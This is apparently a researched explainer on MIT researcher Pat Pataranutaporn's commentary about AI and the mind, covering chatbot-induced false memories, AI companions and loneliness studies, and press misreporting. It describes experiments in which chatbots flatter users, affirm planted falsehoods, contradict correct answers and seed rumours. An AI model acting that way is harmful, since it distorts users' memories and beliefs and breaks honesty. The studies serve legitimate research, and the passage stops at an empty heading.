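# Pat Pataranutaporn's public talks and media commentary on AI's effects on human minds

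## Who is Pat Pataranutaporn, and where has he spoken about AI and the mind?

Pat Pataranutaporn is a Thai technologist and an assistant professor at the MIT Media Lab. He studies how people and AI systems influence each other. Since 2024 he has argued in an op-ed, on podcasts, in the press and on stage that chatbots can distort users' memories, make users dependent on them and weaken skills that users stop practicing. He also thinks designers could build chatbots that do the opposite, and he has spent years trying to build such systems.

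He wrote his doctorate in the Media Lab's Fluid Interfaces group under Pattie Maes, who has argued that AI should augment human thinking rather than replace it. He joined the faculty on 1 September 2025, according to The Story Thailand's *MIT Media Lab appoints Dr. Pat Pataranutaporn as Assistant Professor*. His official MIT Media Lab profile, *Pat Pataranutaporn*, lists him as the founding director of a research group called Cyborg Psychology. The group mainly studies how using AI improves or diminishes ordinary people's learning, decision-making, critical thinking and creativity.

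He and Maes also direct Advancing Humans with AI (AHA), a research programme started in 2025 and shared by several Media Lab professors. He has said that "Humans" comes before "AI" in the name because smarter technology matters little to him if it does not make people smarter.

Because of these posts, he often speaks about experiments he helped to run, and he has a stake in some of what he discusses. MIT Media Lab lists OpenAI and Microsoft Research among his collaborators, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT, one of the products whose effects he warns about. Another collaborator is KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank, which gave him a fellowship during his doctorate. MIT Media Lab also reported that the AHA programme launched ImpactBench, a set of tests that scores AI models by their effects on people, on 7 October 2026. When he calls for such tests in public, he is partly recommending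 his own team's work.

### Sycophancy, anthropomorphism and AI companions

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. Pataranutaporn says he first noticed it in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. He asked for something that did not exist, and the model produced a link that led nowhere. He told the story in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Life, Automated*.

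Most researchers would call an invented link a hallucination, a confident falsehood that a model can produce without any tendency to please the user. Pataranutaporn counts it as sycophancy because the model met his request at the expense of the truth. Flattery is a clearer example of sycophancy. The podcast's host, Jess Love, joked that her chatbot rates her interview questions far more highly than her producer does.

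Anthropomorphism means attributing a mind, feelings or intentions to a machine. Pataranutaporn usually illustrates it with ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA followed a script and could not compose a new answer, yet people credited it with a deep understanding of their troubles. He told Love that in his group's research, people saw more agency and empathy in generative chatbots, which compose their replies with a large language model, than in scripted ones. In his account, what the chatbot does and what the user imagines behind the screen multiply each other's effects.

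Pataranutaporn's MIT colleague Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with technology for decades, calls the chatbot's use of the word "I" its original sin. Pataranutaporn finds the point interesting but replies that people played roles and invented worlds long before computers, and he does not want to abolish that kind of imagining. A cinema audience knows it can walk out. He becomes concerned when users can no longer tell that they have entered a fiction, or when somebody uses the fiction to manipulate them.

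An AI companion is a chatbot used for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. This includes dedicated romance apps, and also a general assistant that someone first opened for help with a draft and later confided in. Love told her listeners, citing a Pew survey from the summer of 2026, that about half of American adults use a chatbot and about 10% use one for advice or emotional support. She put the share who use AI for companionship at 4%, and thought it might be much higher among young people.

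### The op-ed and the long interviews

Pataranutaporn became a public critic of chatbots in August 2024, when he and the legal scholar Robert Mahari published an op-ed in *MIT Technology Review*. They warned of "addictive intelligence", their term for AI that hooks users by giving them whatever they want. The danger was hypothetical at the time. He later told the Ryan Institute on Complexity that a couple of weeks after the op-ed, he received an email from Laurie Segall, an investigative journalist who was looking into the death of Sewell Setzer III. Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot encouraged him.

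Pataranutaporn describes the case as a turning point. Before it, he had worked more on what AI could do for people, such as personalised lessons or help with long-term thinking. Afterwards he turned towards psychological risks. The shift was probably more gradual than this suggests. On 30 August 2024, within weeks of the op-ed, *The Atlantic* ran an article on chatbots and false memories, a subject his group was already studying. His work on harm had begun before Segall wrote to him, but the case seems to have led him to spend more time on it and talk about it more urgently.

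Four long interviews followed, for different audiences. In March 2025 he appeared on *Amplifying Cognition*, Ross Dawson's podcast for people who want to think and work better with AI. In May 2025 he and Maes were guests on *Your Undivided Attention*, the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns against technology designed to capture attention. According to MIT Media Lab's *Echo Chambers of One* (2025), the episode dealt with companions that are always available and endlessly agreeable, and with the dependence and social withdrawal that may follow. The Center was a sympathetic host, and its introduction to the episode calls companion bots products "engineered to hold your attention", which is the Center's wording, not his.

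Segall interviewed him again in May 2026 on her own programme, which covers technology from its users' point of view. She also brought in members of his team, and opened with her evening at a pop-up café in New York where customers went on video dates with AI characters. *My AI Boyfriend*, the publisher Mostly Human's page for the interview, presents the team's proposed labels for AI models as a tool for parents and ordinary users. It also quotes him as saying "Her is Here", a reference to the 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an operating system.

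One remark attributed to Pataranutaporn from that conversation, that AI is the new social media, is almost certainly Segall's. StationLM's *My AI Boyfriend* (2026), a transcript with a machine-made summary, credits it to him. But in the transcript, the sentence comes in the middle of a question, and the speaker immediately continues with "But you said".

*Life, Automated*, published on 5 August 2026, comes from the Ryan Institute on Complexity at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. Love, who trained as a cognitive psychologist and now writes about science for a general audience, told Pataranutaporn that she sometimes uses a chatbot as a diary that answers back. When she asked whether the habit might be making her self-absorbed, he said that researchers still know very little about long-term effects. He said much the same about mainstream AI as a whole, because people have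 not been using it for long. One-line press quotations rarely include such caveats, so the long interviews are a better guide to what he thinks.

The episode also appears on the website of KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, as *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)*. KQED distributes the podcast and did not interview him separately.

### On stage

His earlier talks were mostly hopeful. While still a doctoral student, he offered a session for ADFEST, an advertising festival in Thailand, on how AI might augment intelligence, creativity and decision-making. The organisers' notice, *Designing Our Cyborg Future with Human-AI Symbiosis*, described a future of cyborgs with "wonder, wisdom, and well-being" and did not mention risk. His one known TEDx talk, *Prototyping the Impossible*, also predates his warnings about chatbots and the mind, and he has no known TED or TEDx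 talk on that subject.

Pataranutaporn spoke to a broader public at the Atlantic Festival in September 2025, in a conversation with Hanna Rosin, a senior editor at *The Atlantic*. The festival was in New York for the first time in its 17-year history, and the magazine invited more than 100 speakers from business, culture and politics, according to Downtown Alliance's *The Atlantic Festival Will Bring Star Power to PAC NYC* (2025). He and Rosin surveyed the future of human-AI interaction and how to design technology that helps people flourish, according to the published account of their session, a single sentence in MIT Media Lab's *The Atlantic Festival 2025* (2025).

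Stylus (2025), a trend-research company, summarised the festival's AI panels together. It reported that speakers cited research suggesting that a person's idea of an AI affects both how they treat it and how it responds, and that they urged the audience to put human creativity and cognition first when developing AI products. Stylus did not name who cited the research. It may well have been Pataranutaporn, because the point closely matches a finding from the Fluid Interfaces group that he had explained to *Scientific American* two years earlier, but this is a guess.

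His other appearances are even less well documented. According to one undated line on an MIT Media Lab page, he and his fellow panellists argued at a symposium of MIT's programme on the Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) that AI for education needs a different design. The same page lists him and his Media Lab colleague Danielle Wood at KBTG Techtopia, an event in Thailand run by his former fellowship sponsor, but does not report what he said there.

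By September 2026, measuring AI's effects on people had become his main public theme. He was due to speak on 30 September at EmTech Future, *MIT Technology Review*'s conference for business leaders, researchers and engineers. The advance programme, MIT Media Lab's *ML @ EmTech Future 2026* (2026), lists his ten-minute talk, "Measuring AI's Human Impact", followed by a panel with him and three colleagues who work on bionic limbs, sensing and brain implants.

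### In the press

The MIT Media Lab lists about fifty items under Pataranutaporn's selected press, the latest from August 2025. They include interviews, reports on his research, articles from MIT's news office and a Netflix announcement, so an outlet's presence on the list does not prove that he spoke to a reporter there. Notices from the lab and from MIT News' *In the Media* show that he did speak to reporters at some of the outlets. The table separates those cases from coverage where his part is less certain.

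| Outlet | Date | Subject | His part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* | October 2023 | How users' assumptions about a chatbot change its replies | Interviewed |
| *The Guardian* | June 2024 | Future You, his chatbot that plays the user's older self | Report on his project |
| *The Atlantic* | August 2024 | Chatbots that mislead users and implant false memories | Listed coverage |
| Bloomberg | March 2025 | ChatGPT use and loneliness | Report on research with OpenAI |
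| *TIME* | June 2025 | AI versions of the dead | Listed coverage |
| Bloomberg | August 2025 | AI that makes people believe falsehoods | Listed coverage |
| *The Guardian* | Undated | Health answers from AI without disclaimers | Quoted |
| CBS News | Undated | His findings on human-AI interaction | Interviewed |
| *Scientific American* | Undated | AI agents for personal tasks | Interviewed, with the graduate student Manuel Cherep |
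| CNN | 8 October 2026 | Live conversation with the host Brianna Keilar | Interviewed |

Reporters tend to call him for a short description of a worry about AI. He told *Scientific American* that there is a "narrative crisis about AI", in which people fear the technology while companies release cute tools. In Kwek's *Some of tech's CEO suite is cloning itself with AI*, he said that a digital double can take on the identity of someone a user already trusts, and he called this the risk of identity "becoming programmable". Such quotes describe his concerns but don't give evidence for them.

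Some of the coverage is republished. The Story Thailand's report of his appointment shares much of its wording with the laboratory's announcement, and the Media Lab reposts the openings of articles that first ran elsewhere. Counting these copies as separate appearances would exaggerate how often he has spoken.

### Wider audiences, and fiction

The press list also shows how his public image changed. In 2022 and 2023, journalists wrote about his part in sending plastic-eating enzymes into space. In 2024, many general readers came to know him as the inventor of Future You, and at least ten items on the list are about that chatbot or the idea behind it. From spring 2025, the headlines turn to loneliness, dependence and children.

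Parents have become a distinct audience for him. He told Love that AI labels should let a parent see which models might support a child and which might harm one. To make the case, he described how he watched a lot of television as a boy, but his parents chose the programmes and talked with him about what he had learned. Attendance figures for his talks are scarce, but the laboratory reports that a 2021 workshop on virtual AI humans, which he helped to organise, drew more than 1,600 people online and over 200 in person.

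The Thai technology outlet Techsauce covered a Media Lab forum for Southeast Asia in 2022, and the Thai design magazine *art4d* ran an article on Pataranutaporn in October 2023, before he was known for criticising chatbots. He reached a much larger audience as co-creator and writer of *Tomorrow and I*, a Thai science-fiction anthology series that Netflix released in 2024.

The fiction is linked to his research with the Fluid Interfaces group, which found that a user's beliefs about a chatbot alter the conversation. The films and series that supply those beliefs may therefore have some effect on it too. In May 2024, he and others discussed in *Scientific American* how art shapes the way people understand and interact with AI.

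## What does he say AI does to memory, and did the press report it correctly?

Pataranutaporn's main claim about memory is that a chatbot's errors can outlast the conversation. In August 2024, he said in *The Atlantic*'s *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that "the model hallucination doesn't end" with a given AI tool but "continues, and can make us hallucinate as well," a passage that MIT Media Lab reposted. On this view, someone who reads a false detail on a screen may later remember it as something they saw themselves.

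A year later he told the Bloomberg columnist F.D. Flam that this is a very different process from fooling people with deepfakes. Someone who wants to spread a false story doesn't have to build a convincing copy of the *New York Times* website, only persuade people that they once read the story there. "People don't usually question their own memory," he said. The distinction is useful because people usually can't check a memory against an original, as they can with a fake page.

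He bases these claims on three experiments that his group ran with Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine. For about fifty years, Loftus has studied false memories, which are recollections of things that did not happen or that happened differently. In 1974 she and a colleague showed people a film of a car accident and found that their estimates of the cars' speed depended on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "bumped". In a 1995 study she led a quarter of the participants to falsely remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children. In a larger replication in 2023, the share was 35%. Loftus told *The Atlantic* that one of the most powerful techniques, for a human or an AI, is to slip a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question.

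### The robbery video

The first experiment applied that technique to a chatbot. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. The participants then played a short game of Pac-Man, after which the researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 50.

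The control group answered no questions before the memory test. Another group filled in a written survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which did not comment on the answers. The last group answered them from a generative chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which responded to every answer. The researchers introduced both chatbots as police chatbots.

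Everyone then rated statements about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory whenever a participant leaned towards yes on one of the five false details. A week later, 194 of the 200 took the test again.

| Group | False memories out of five, same day | One week later | Generative chatbot's multiple, same day | One week later |
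|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generative chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 | – | – |

The most widely repeated figure, "over three times" as many false memories as the control group, comes from the first day. By the second test, the generative chatbot group had hardly changed, but the control and survey groups had developed more false memories. The chatbot group then had 1.8 times as many as the control group, down from 3.4, and 1.3 times as many as the survey group, down from 1.7. The difference from the control group was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the difference from the survey group was not (p = 0.148). With fewer than 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The chatbot may still have caused more false memories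 than the survey, but the experiment gives good evidence of this only for the first day.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the survey and control groups got worse because people confuse what they saw with what they later heard or imagined. The memory test may also have contributed, because it exposed every participant, including the control group, to suggestion on the first day. Its questions included whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car and whether one of the robbers had a tattoo.

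The result for confidence held up somewhat better. After a week, people who had talked to the generative chatbot rated their confidence in their false memories at 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.68 in the control group. They were also more confident than people who had used the scripted chatbot, but the difference from the survey group fell just short of statistical significance.

The team also looked for traits that make people susceptible, but this part is weaker. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that factors such as age, gender and education would matter, and none of those three did. Of the 17 variables analyzed, only little experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, and an interest in crime were significant. The researchers treated this as support for their prediction, which is generous, because one or two variables may reach significance by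 luck when that many are tested at once.

### The chatbot's instructions

The generative chatbot's behavior in this experiment depended heavily on its prompt. The researchers told it to treat an answer as consistent with the evidence if the answer matched either the truth or the planted falsehood. In most cases the prompt also asked for supporting detail. When one participant agreed about the camera and the car, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces.

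When another participant correctly doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have," and added that a tattoo might have been hard to notice. The participant later reported having seen one.

Chan and colleagues call sycophancy a critical factor in people's confidence in their false memories. That fits the camera exchange but not the tattoo exchange. A sycophantic chatbot would have accepted the participant's doubt, but this one cited police records to contradict a participant who was right.

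The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the language model from the effect of feedback. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the written survey (p = 0.594), so there is no clear sign that being questioned by a chatbot is enough to make people more suggestible. The generative chatbot also commented on each answer. A scripted chatbot that replied "Correct, well done" might have produced nearly as many false memories, but the team did not test one. Psychologists had already found in 2001 that confirmatory feedback from an interviewer increases false memories.

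There was no human interviewer for comparison either. In its summary of the project, MIT Media Lab goes further than the data when it says AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". In an earlier experiment that the team cites, a social robot that gave people wrong information influenced them about as strongly as a human did.

### Edited photographs, and videos of the dead

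For the second experiment the group turned to pictures. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 photographs, about five seconds for each. The set included personal pictures, politicians shaking hands and a portrait of an astronaut. After another game of Pac-Man, participants went through the set again in one of four versions:

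- the original photographs (the control group);
- the photographs after the researchers had altered 12 of them with Photoshop's AI tools, for instance by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle;
- five-second AI-generated videos made from the original photographs;
- five-second AI-generated videos made from the altered set.

Then the researchers asked everyone about the originals. On the 12 pictures that had an altered version, the control group averaged 2.3 false memories. The average was 2.8 for the group shown videos of the originals, 3.8 for the group shown altered photographs, and 4.6 for the group shown videos of altered photographs, which is 2.05 times the control group's. The groups did not differ significantly on the other 12 pictures, which is good evidence that the edits caused the extra errors.

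People in the last group were also more sure of their false memories, rating their confidence at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.5 in the control group. Changes to the setting, such as the time of day, produced the steepest rise in false memories. The researchers put the rate at 2.2 times the control group's, but it is 3.5 times by the averages they report (33.3% against 9.5%).

The memories were weak because participants had seen strangers' photographs for only a few seconds. The test came minutes later. Some participants may have mixed up the two sets, which is a milder failure than misremembering a major event in their own lives. The researchers did not test whether the errors lasted or whether a correction would have removed them. They expect repeated exposure to strengthen the effect.

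One of their motivating examples was a TikTok trend of using AI to animate photographs of dead relatives. Pataranutaporn and his co-authors warned that such simulated encounters may blur the line between real and fabricated memories, and so affect how people remember those they have lost. MIT Media Lab lists *TIME*'s article on "AI resurrection" among the press for this research. Pataranutaporn is not simply opposed to AI versions of people. He was the first author of a 2023 paper, *Living Memories*, which presented AI-generated characters as digital mementos.

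The experiment offers little support for the specific worry about animating photos of the dead. The closest comparison is the group that saw unaltered pictures turned into videos. That group had 1.25 times as many false memories as the control group, but the team did not report this difference as significant. However, a five-second clip of a stranger is a poor substitute for a moving image of one's mother, and nobody in the study was grieving or watched a clip repeatedly.

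The press mostly passed over his view that the same effect might be put to good use. In both papers, he and his co-authors suggest that therapists could one day use AI to soften traumatic memories. *Synthetic Human Memories* adds that an edited picture of a past speech, with better posture and more confident gestures, might raise the speaker's self-esteem. He and his co-authors want strict ethical guidelines and professional supervision for the therapy. They have not tested either idea.

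### Misleading summaries and chats

The third experiment is the closest to everyday use because it involved reading an article and then asking an AI about it. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, divided 180 people into five groups. After reading an article, one group did nothing further, two read an AI summary (one honest, one misleading), and two discussed the article with a chatbot (one honest, one misleading).

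Hedrih (2026) writes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost, that each group had 36 people. The articles covered elections in Thailand, drug development, and shoplifting in Britain. The AI was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The memory test had ten questions about real points in the article and five about the planted falsehoods.

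People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. They were also less confident about the true points than people in the honest groups. Including an honest chatbot makes this design more informative than the robbery experiment, because it shows that the falsehoods caused the harm, rather than chatting itself.

The size of the effect is less certain. According to an unsigned blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers*, the misleading chatbot led users to form 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group, but neither the paper's abstract nor Hedrih gives that number. The post also describes a conversation about shop security in which the chatbot mentioned a rumour that government grants to small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked what the user thought about balancing security and privacy. Loftus had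 described this technique of putting a falsehood inside a question about something else.

The researchers write in their abstract that misleading summaries increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Hedrih also notes that the researchers tested people immediately, on material with no personal importance, and gave them a single source. Outside a laboratory, people can look up a claim that matters to them.

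### Would an ordinary chatbot do this?

In all three experiments the researchers chose the falsehoods, and none measured how often an ordinary chatbot's own mistakes end up in someone's memory. Pataranutaporn's line in *The Atlantic* is about those mistakes, so it is a reasonable extrapolation, not a finding. For it to come true, a model has to produce a false detail, and the user has to accept it and then forget where it came from. The experiments support the later steps, but how often the whole sequence happens is unknown.

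Research on beliefs suggests that a chatbot's effect on people depends heavily on its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models could persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory, but a simple instruction to give only accurate information greatly reduced that effect. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Later corrections also reversed the change in belief.

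If memories respond in a similar way, the main danger comes from whoever writes the AI's instructions, such as a dishonest company or a careless police force. The robbery experiment would then be a good reason to be wary of AI interrogators, but we couldn't infer much from it about ordinary uses, such as asking a chatbot about a recipe. Still, an instruction to be accurate can't prevent every accidental error, and a memory may be harder to correct than an opinion.

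No independent team seems to have repeated any of the three memory experiments by late 2026. The clearest outside scepticism came from Philip Beaman, a psychologist at the University of Reading, who commented on the image study in The Phoblographer's *Are AI Edited Photos Killing Our Beloved Memories* (2025). He said that memories can be altered only to a very limited degree, though he thought the speed and ease of AI editing were new. The results fit his view fairly well, since participants misremembered details like a hoodie or the weather but none remembered a different robbery.

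### How the press told it

Flam's August 2025 column is the fullest popular account of the three studies. It gets the gist right but several details wrong. It correctly reports that the chatbot produced 1.7 times as many false memories as written questions did, that the false memories persisted for a week, and that younger people were somewhat more susceptible to edited images.

Flam described three groups in the robbery experiment but left out the scripted chatbot group. Without that group, readers can't tell that the chatbot's feedback seems to have mattered more than the chat format.

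Flam also wrote that about a third of the participants who got misleading questions later recalled the robbers arriving by car. The researchers give no separate figure for the car. Flam's figure probably comes from their 36.4%, which is the generative chatbot group's average of 1.82 false memories divided by the five misleading questions, and so is a share of answers rather than of people. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract refers to 36.4% of "users' responses" but its results section refers to 36.4% of "users".

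The share of people affected was much higher, so on this point the column understated the result. The group averaged 1.82 false memories per person, with a standard deviation of 1.24. At least 68% of the group therefore had one or more false memories, because the share cannot be lower than the square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares (3.31 / 4.85).

It also named Pataranutaporn as lead author of all three studies, but he is first author of only two. Samantha Chan comes first on the robbery paper, which credits Chan, Pataranutaporn and Aditya Suri with equal contributions.

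Flam's description of the image study has larger errors. Flam says one group saw videos of altered images and another saw videos of entirely AI-generated images. The videos were actually made from either the original or the altered photographs, and no group saw wholly invented scenes. Flam also says any level of AI manipulation led to significantly more false memories, but the researchers did not report a significant increase for videos made from unaltered photographs.

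The column is partly right that participants knew they were looking at AI-made content. The researchers told them at the start that they would see "filtered" versions of the pictures and give feedback on the filter. The second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image", but nobody told participants which details had changed. Since every group saw such a label, the experiment can't show how much a label helps.

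*New Scientist* covered the image study in September 2024. According to MIT News's summary, the article quoted Chan and not Pataranutaporn. Chan was most worried about users who don't know that a picture has changed. The study did not test that situation directly, because of the labels.

Other outlets were less accurate. The Phoblographer, retelling *New Scientist*'s report, described the robbery experiment as one about AI-edited videos of a crime, but the video was genuine and the suggestions came from questions. The technology columnist Mike Elgan (2024), in *Synthetic human memories*, wrote that edited photographs can alter people's memories of things they "experienced in real life", although participants had only looked at pictures the researchers supplied. The newspaper Toronto Caribbean gave "What kind of gun was used at the crime scene?" as a sample misleading question and explained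 that the weapon was a knife. That question is not on the researchers' list. The mix-up probably comes from the illustration at the front of the paper, which shows a knife and a question about a non-existent gun. In the experiment, remembering that a robber had pulled a knife on a customer counted as a false memory.

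## Why does he think AI companions are dangerous, and does the evidence agree?

Pataranutaporn thinks AI companions are dangerous because users can get affection from them without giving anything in return. He and Mahari made this case in their August 2024 op-ed, *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’* (Mahari and Pataranutaporn, 2024). They argued that people worry too much about AI's "subversion", such as systems escaping human control, and too little about its "seduction".

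The two men argued that novels, television and even TikTok depend on people to make the content, which limits how much of it will suit any one person. A generative chatbot can produce as much as a user wants, fitted to that user's tastes, and it has no tastes of its own. Someone who hopes for a caring companion will talk in ways that draw out caring replies, creating what they called an "echo chamber of affection". Because the companion needs nothing in return, its user gets no practice at give and take, and may gradually lose the ability to deal with people who have desires of their own. They suggested calling this loss "digital attachment disorder", a term they coined, which is not a medical diagnosis.

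They expected commercial incentives to make things worse. Internet companies already use dark patterns, design choices that keep people on a platform longer, and the same incentives could produce companions that provide "hedonism as a service". But they acknowledged that for many people the alternative to an AI relationship is no relationship at all.

Pataranutaporn has repeated the argument ever since, with small changes. In The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging*, he said that companions train people to have unrealistic expectations of real relationships. He told *The Guardian*, in remarks excerpted by MIT News, that when people talk to AI instead of their parents or friends, "the social fabric degrades" and "You will not develop the skills to go and talk to real humans." This worry differs slightly from the one in the op-ed, because it is about children who may never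 acquire a skill rather than adults who lose one. The main studies he draws on are about adults.

The complaint that lawmakers were ignoring the problem dated quickly. Within about a year, California was considering rules for companion chatbots.

### A chatbot that mirrors its user

The best evidence for the mirroring step comes from an experiment that he and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University published in 2023. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that the chatbot cared about them, some that it would try to deceive them, and the rest that it had no motives. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3 and the other half to a version of ELIZA.

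Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. People in the caring group also rated its advice higher. Their conversations became more positive as they went on, while those of people who thought the chatbot was malicious became more negative.

Pataranutaporn describes this as a feedback loop. A user who expects kindness writes kindly, the chatbot replies in the same tone, and the reply confirms the expectation. He told the Center for Humane Technology that all the participants had talked to the same language model, but half had talked to ELIZA, which is not a language model. The effects were stronger with GPT-3, so people's beliefs about a chatbot explain only part of them.

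The experiment supports a weaker claim than the op-ed makes. Suspicious users' conversations got worse, whereas a chatbot that gave people whatever they wanted should have won them over. GPT-3 seems to have echoed people's tone whether or not they enjoyed the result. Later chatbots may be better at pleasing people, because companies now train them partly on users' ratings. But a single half-hour conversation can't show whether anyone would come back the next day, let alone become addicted.

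### The million ChatGPT logs

To show that AI companionship was no longer theoretical, Mahari and Pataranutaporn wrote that "our analysis of a million ChatGPT interaction logs" had found sexual role-play to be the second most popular use of AI. The op-ed gives no details of the analysis, which almost certainly comes from *Consent in Crisis*, a paper by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) that is mostly about websites' restrictions on AI training data. Pataranutaporn did not co-write that paper.

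The million logs were the entire WildChat dataset, which is public. Longpre and colleagues sorted 100 of its conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o label another 1,000 chosen at random. Sexual role-play made up 12%. With a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error for that figure is about two percentage points, so the small sample is not the main problem.

The main problem is that WildChat's users may not be typical. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT's models through Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users had to consent twice. Longpre and colleagues warned that these users might be unusually technical and more likely than others to test ChatGPT with inappropriate requests. *Clio* (2024) compared WildChat with conversations on Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and found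 that the uses differed significantly. For instance, a large share of WildChat users wanted prompts for an image generator.

The op-ed therefore turned a finding about one unusual website into a claim about AI in general. It also treated sexual role-play as evidence of companionship, although someone who asks a chatbot for an erotic story may feel nothing for it. A year later, Pataranutaporn and his co-authors repeated the claim about a million logs in a paper, again without the caveats.

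OpenAI's own records suggest that intimate use of ChatGPT is rare. A team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that included Pataranutaporn used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as pet names, affection and requests for support (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). On the podcast he spoke of 40 million conversations, probably referring to the "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" in the Media Lab's summary. That figure is close to the roughly 36 million classifications that the paper reports.

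Phang and colleagues looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. In an earlier check, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. Even so, most of these users rarely or never showed most of the signs, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Both results could be right. The two groups of users were different, and OpenAI's classifiers checked for emotional involvement, not sexual content specifically. Neither team studied apps built for romance, where Maes said she was sure such conversations were much more common. Rare use can also involve many people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so 1% would be over 4 million.

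### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

The strongest test of the fears in the op-ed is a trial the Media Lab ran with OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT did worse on all four measures.

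However, participants chose how long to chat instead of being randomly assigned an amount of time, so the trial can't show that chatting longer caused the harm. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, which addresses the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people use chatbots more. But this doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that might lead a participant both to chat more and to feel lonelier.

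The correlation between time spent and change in contact with other people was also modest, at -0.217, so differences in time account for less than 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

Maes said on the podcast that "we don't know what the cause and effect there is" and that "it may go both ways." She thought lonely people might turn to chatbots and become lonelier as a result. Pataranutaporn had just given a simpler account, in which short use helped people until they passed a "certain threshold" and the benefits faded. The paper doesn't establish a threshold, because Fang and colleagues fitted straight lines to the data. The benefit that faded with heavier use was the advantage of voice over text. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but so did contact with other people, and the researchers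 acknowledged that holidays or the season could explain both.

The randomised parts of the study fit the op-ed poorly. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used the engaging voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, though they should have been the most dependent if seduction were the main danger. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent. The adjustment complicates the comparison between voice and text, because the engaging voice led people to chat for longer, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text, which slightly supports the op-ed.

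Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. The endless supply of tailored conversation evidently did not lead most of them into compulsive use. But they were paid $100 to chat with an assistant, and 71.5% had never used a companion app. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants like ChatGPT.

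Some news outlets reported the correlation as causation. In headlines collected in MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*, Gizmodo described lonely people as "even sadder after using chatbots", and Vice described heavy users as "becoming emotionally addicted". Engadget reported only "links", and The Economist also avoided the error, saying it was unclear whether loneliness led to heavy use or the reverse.

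Other research is mixed. Fang and colleagues review earlier studies in which short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. They also mention a finding that the most involved online game players did better than lonely people who played casually, so heavy use isn't always a bad sign. But Pataranutaporn told the Ryan Institute on Complexity that in a recent Stanford study, people in a relationship with a sycophantic AI came to feel that human relationships took more effort, and preferred the AI. That would be closer to "digital attachment disorder" than anything in his own trial, which measured how much contact people had with family and friends but not how well they got on with them.

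### What people with AI partners report

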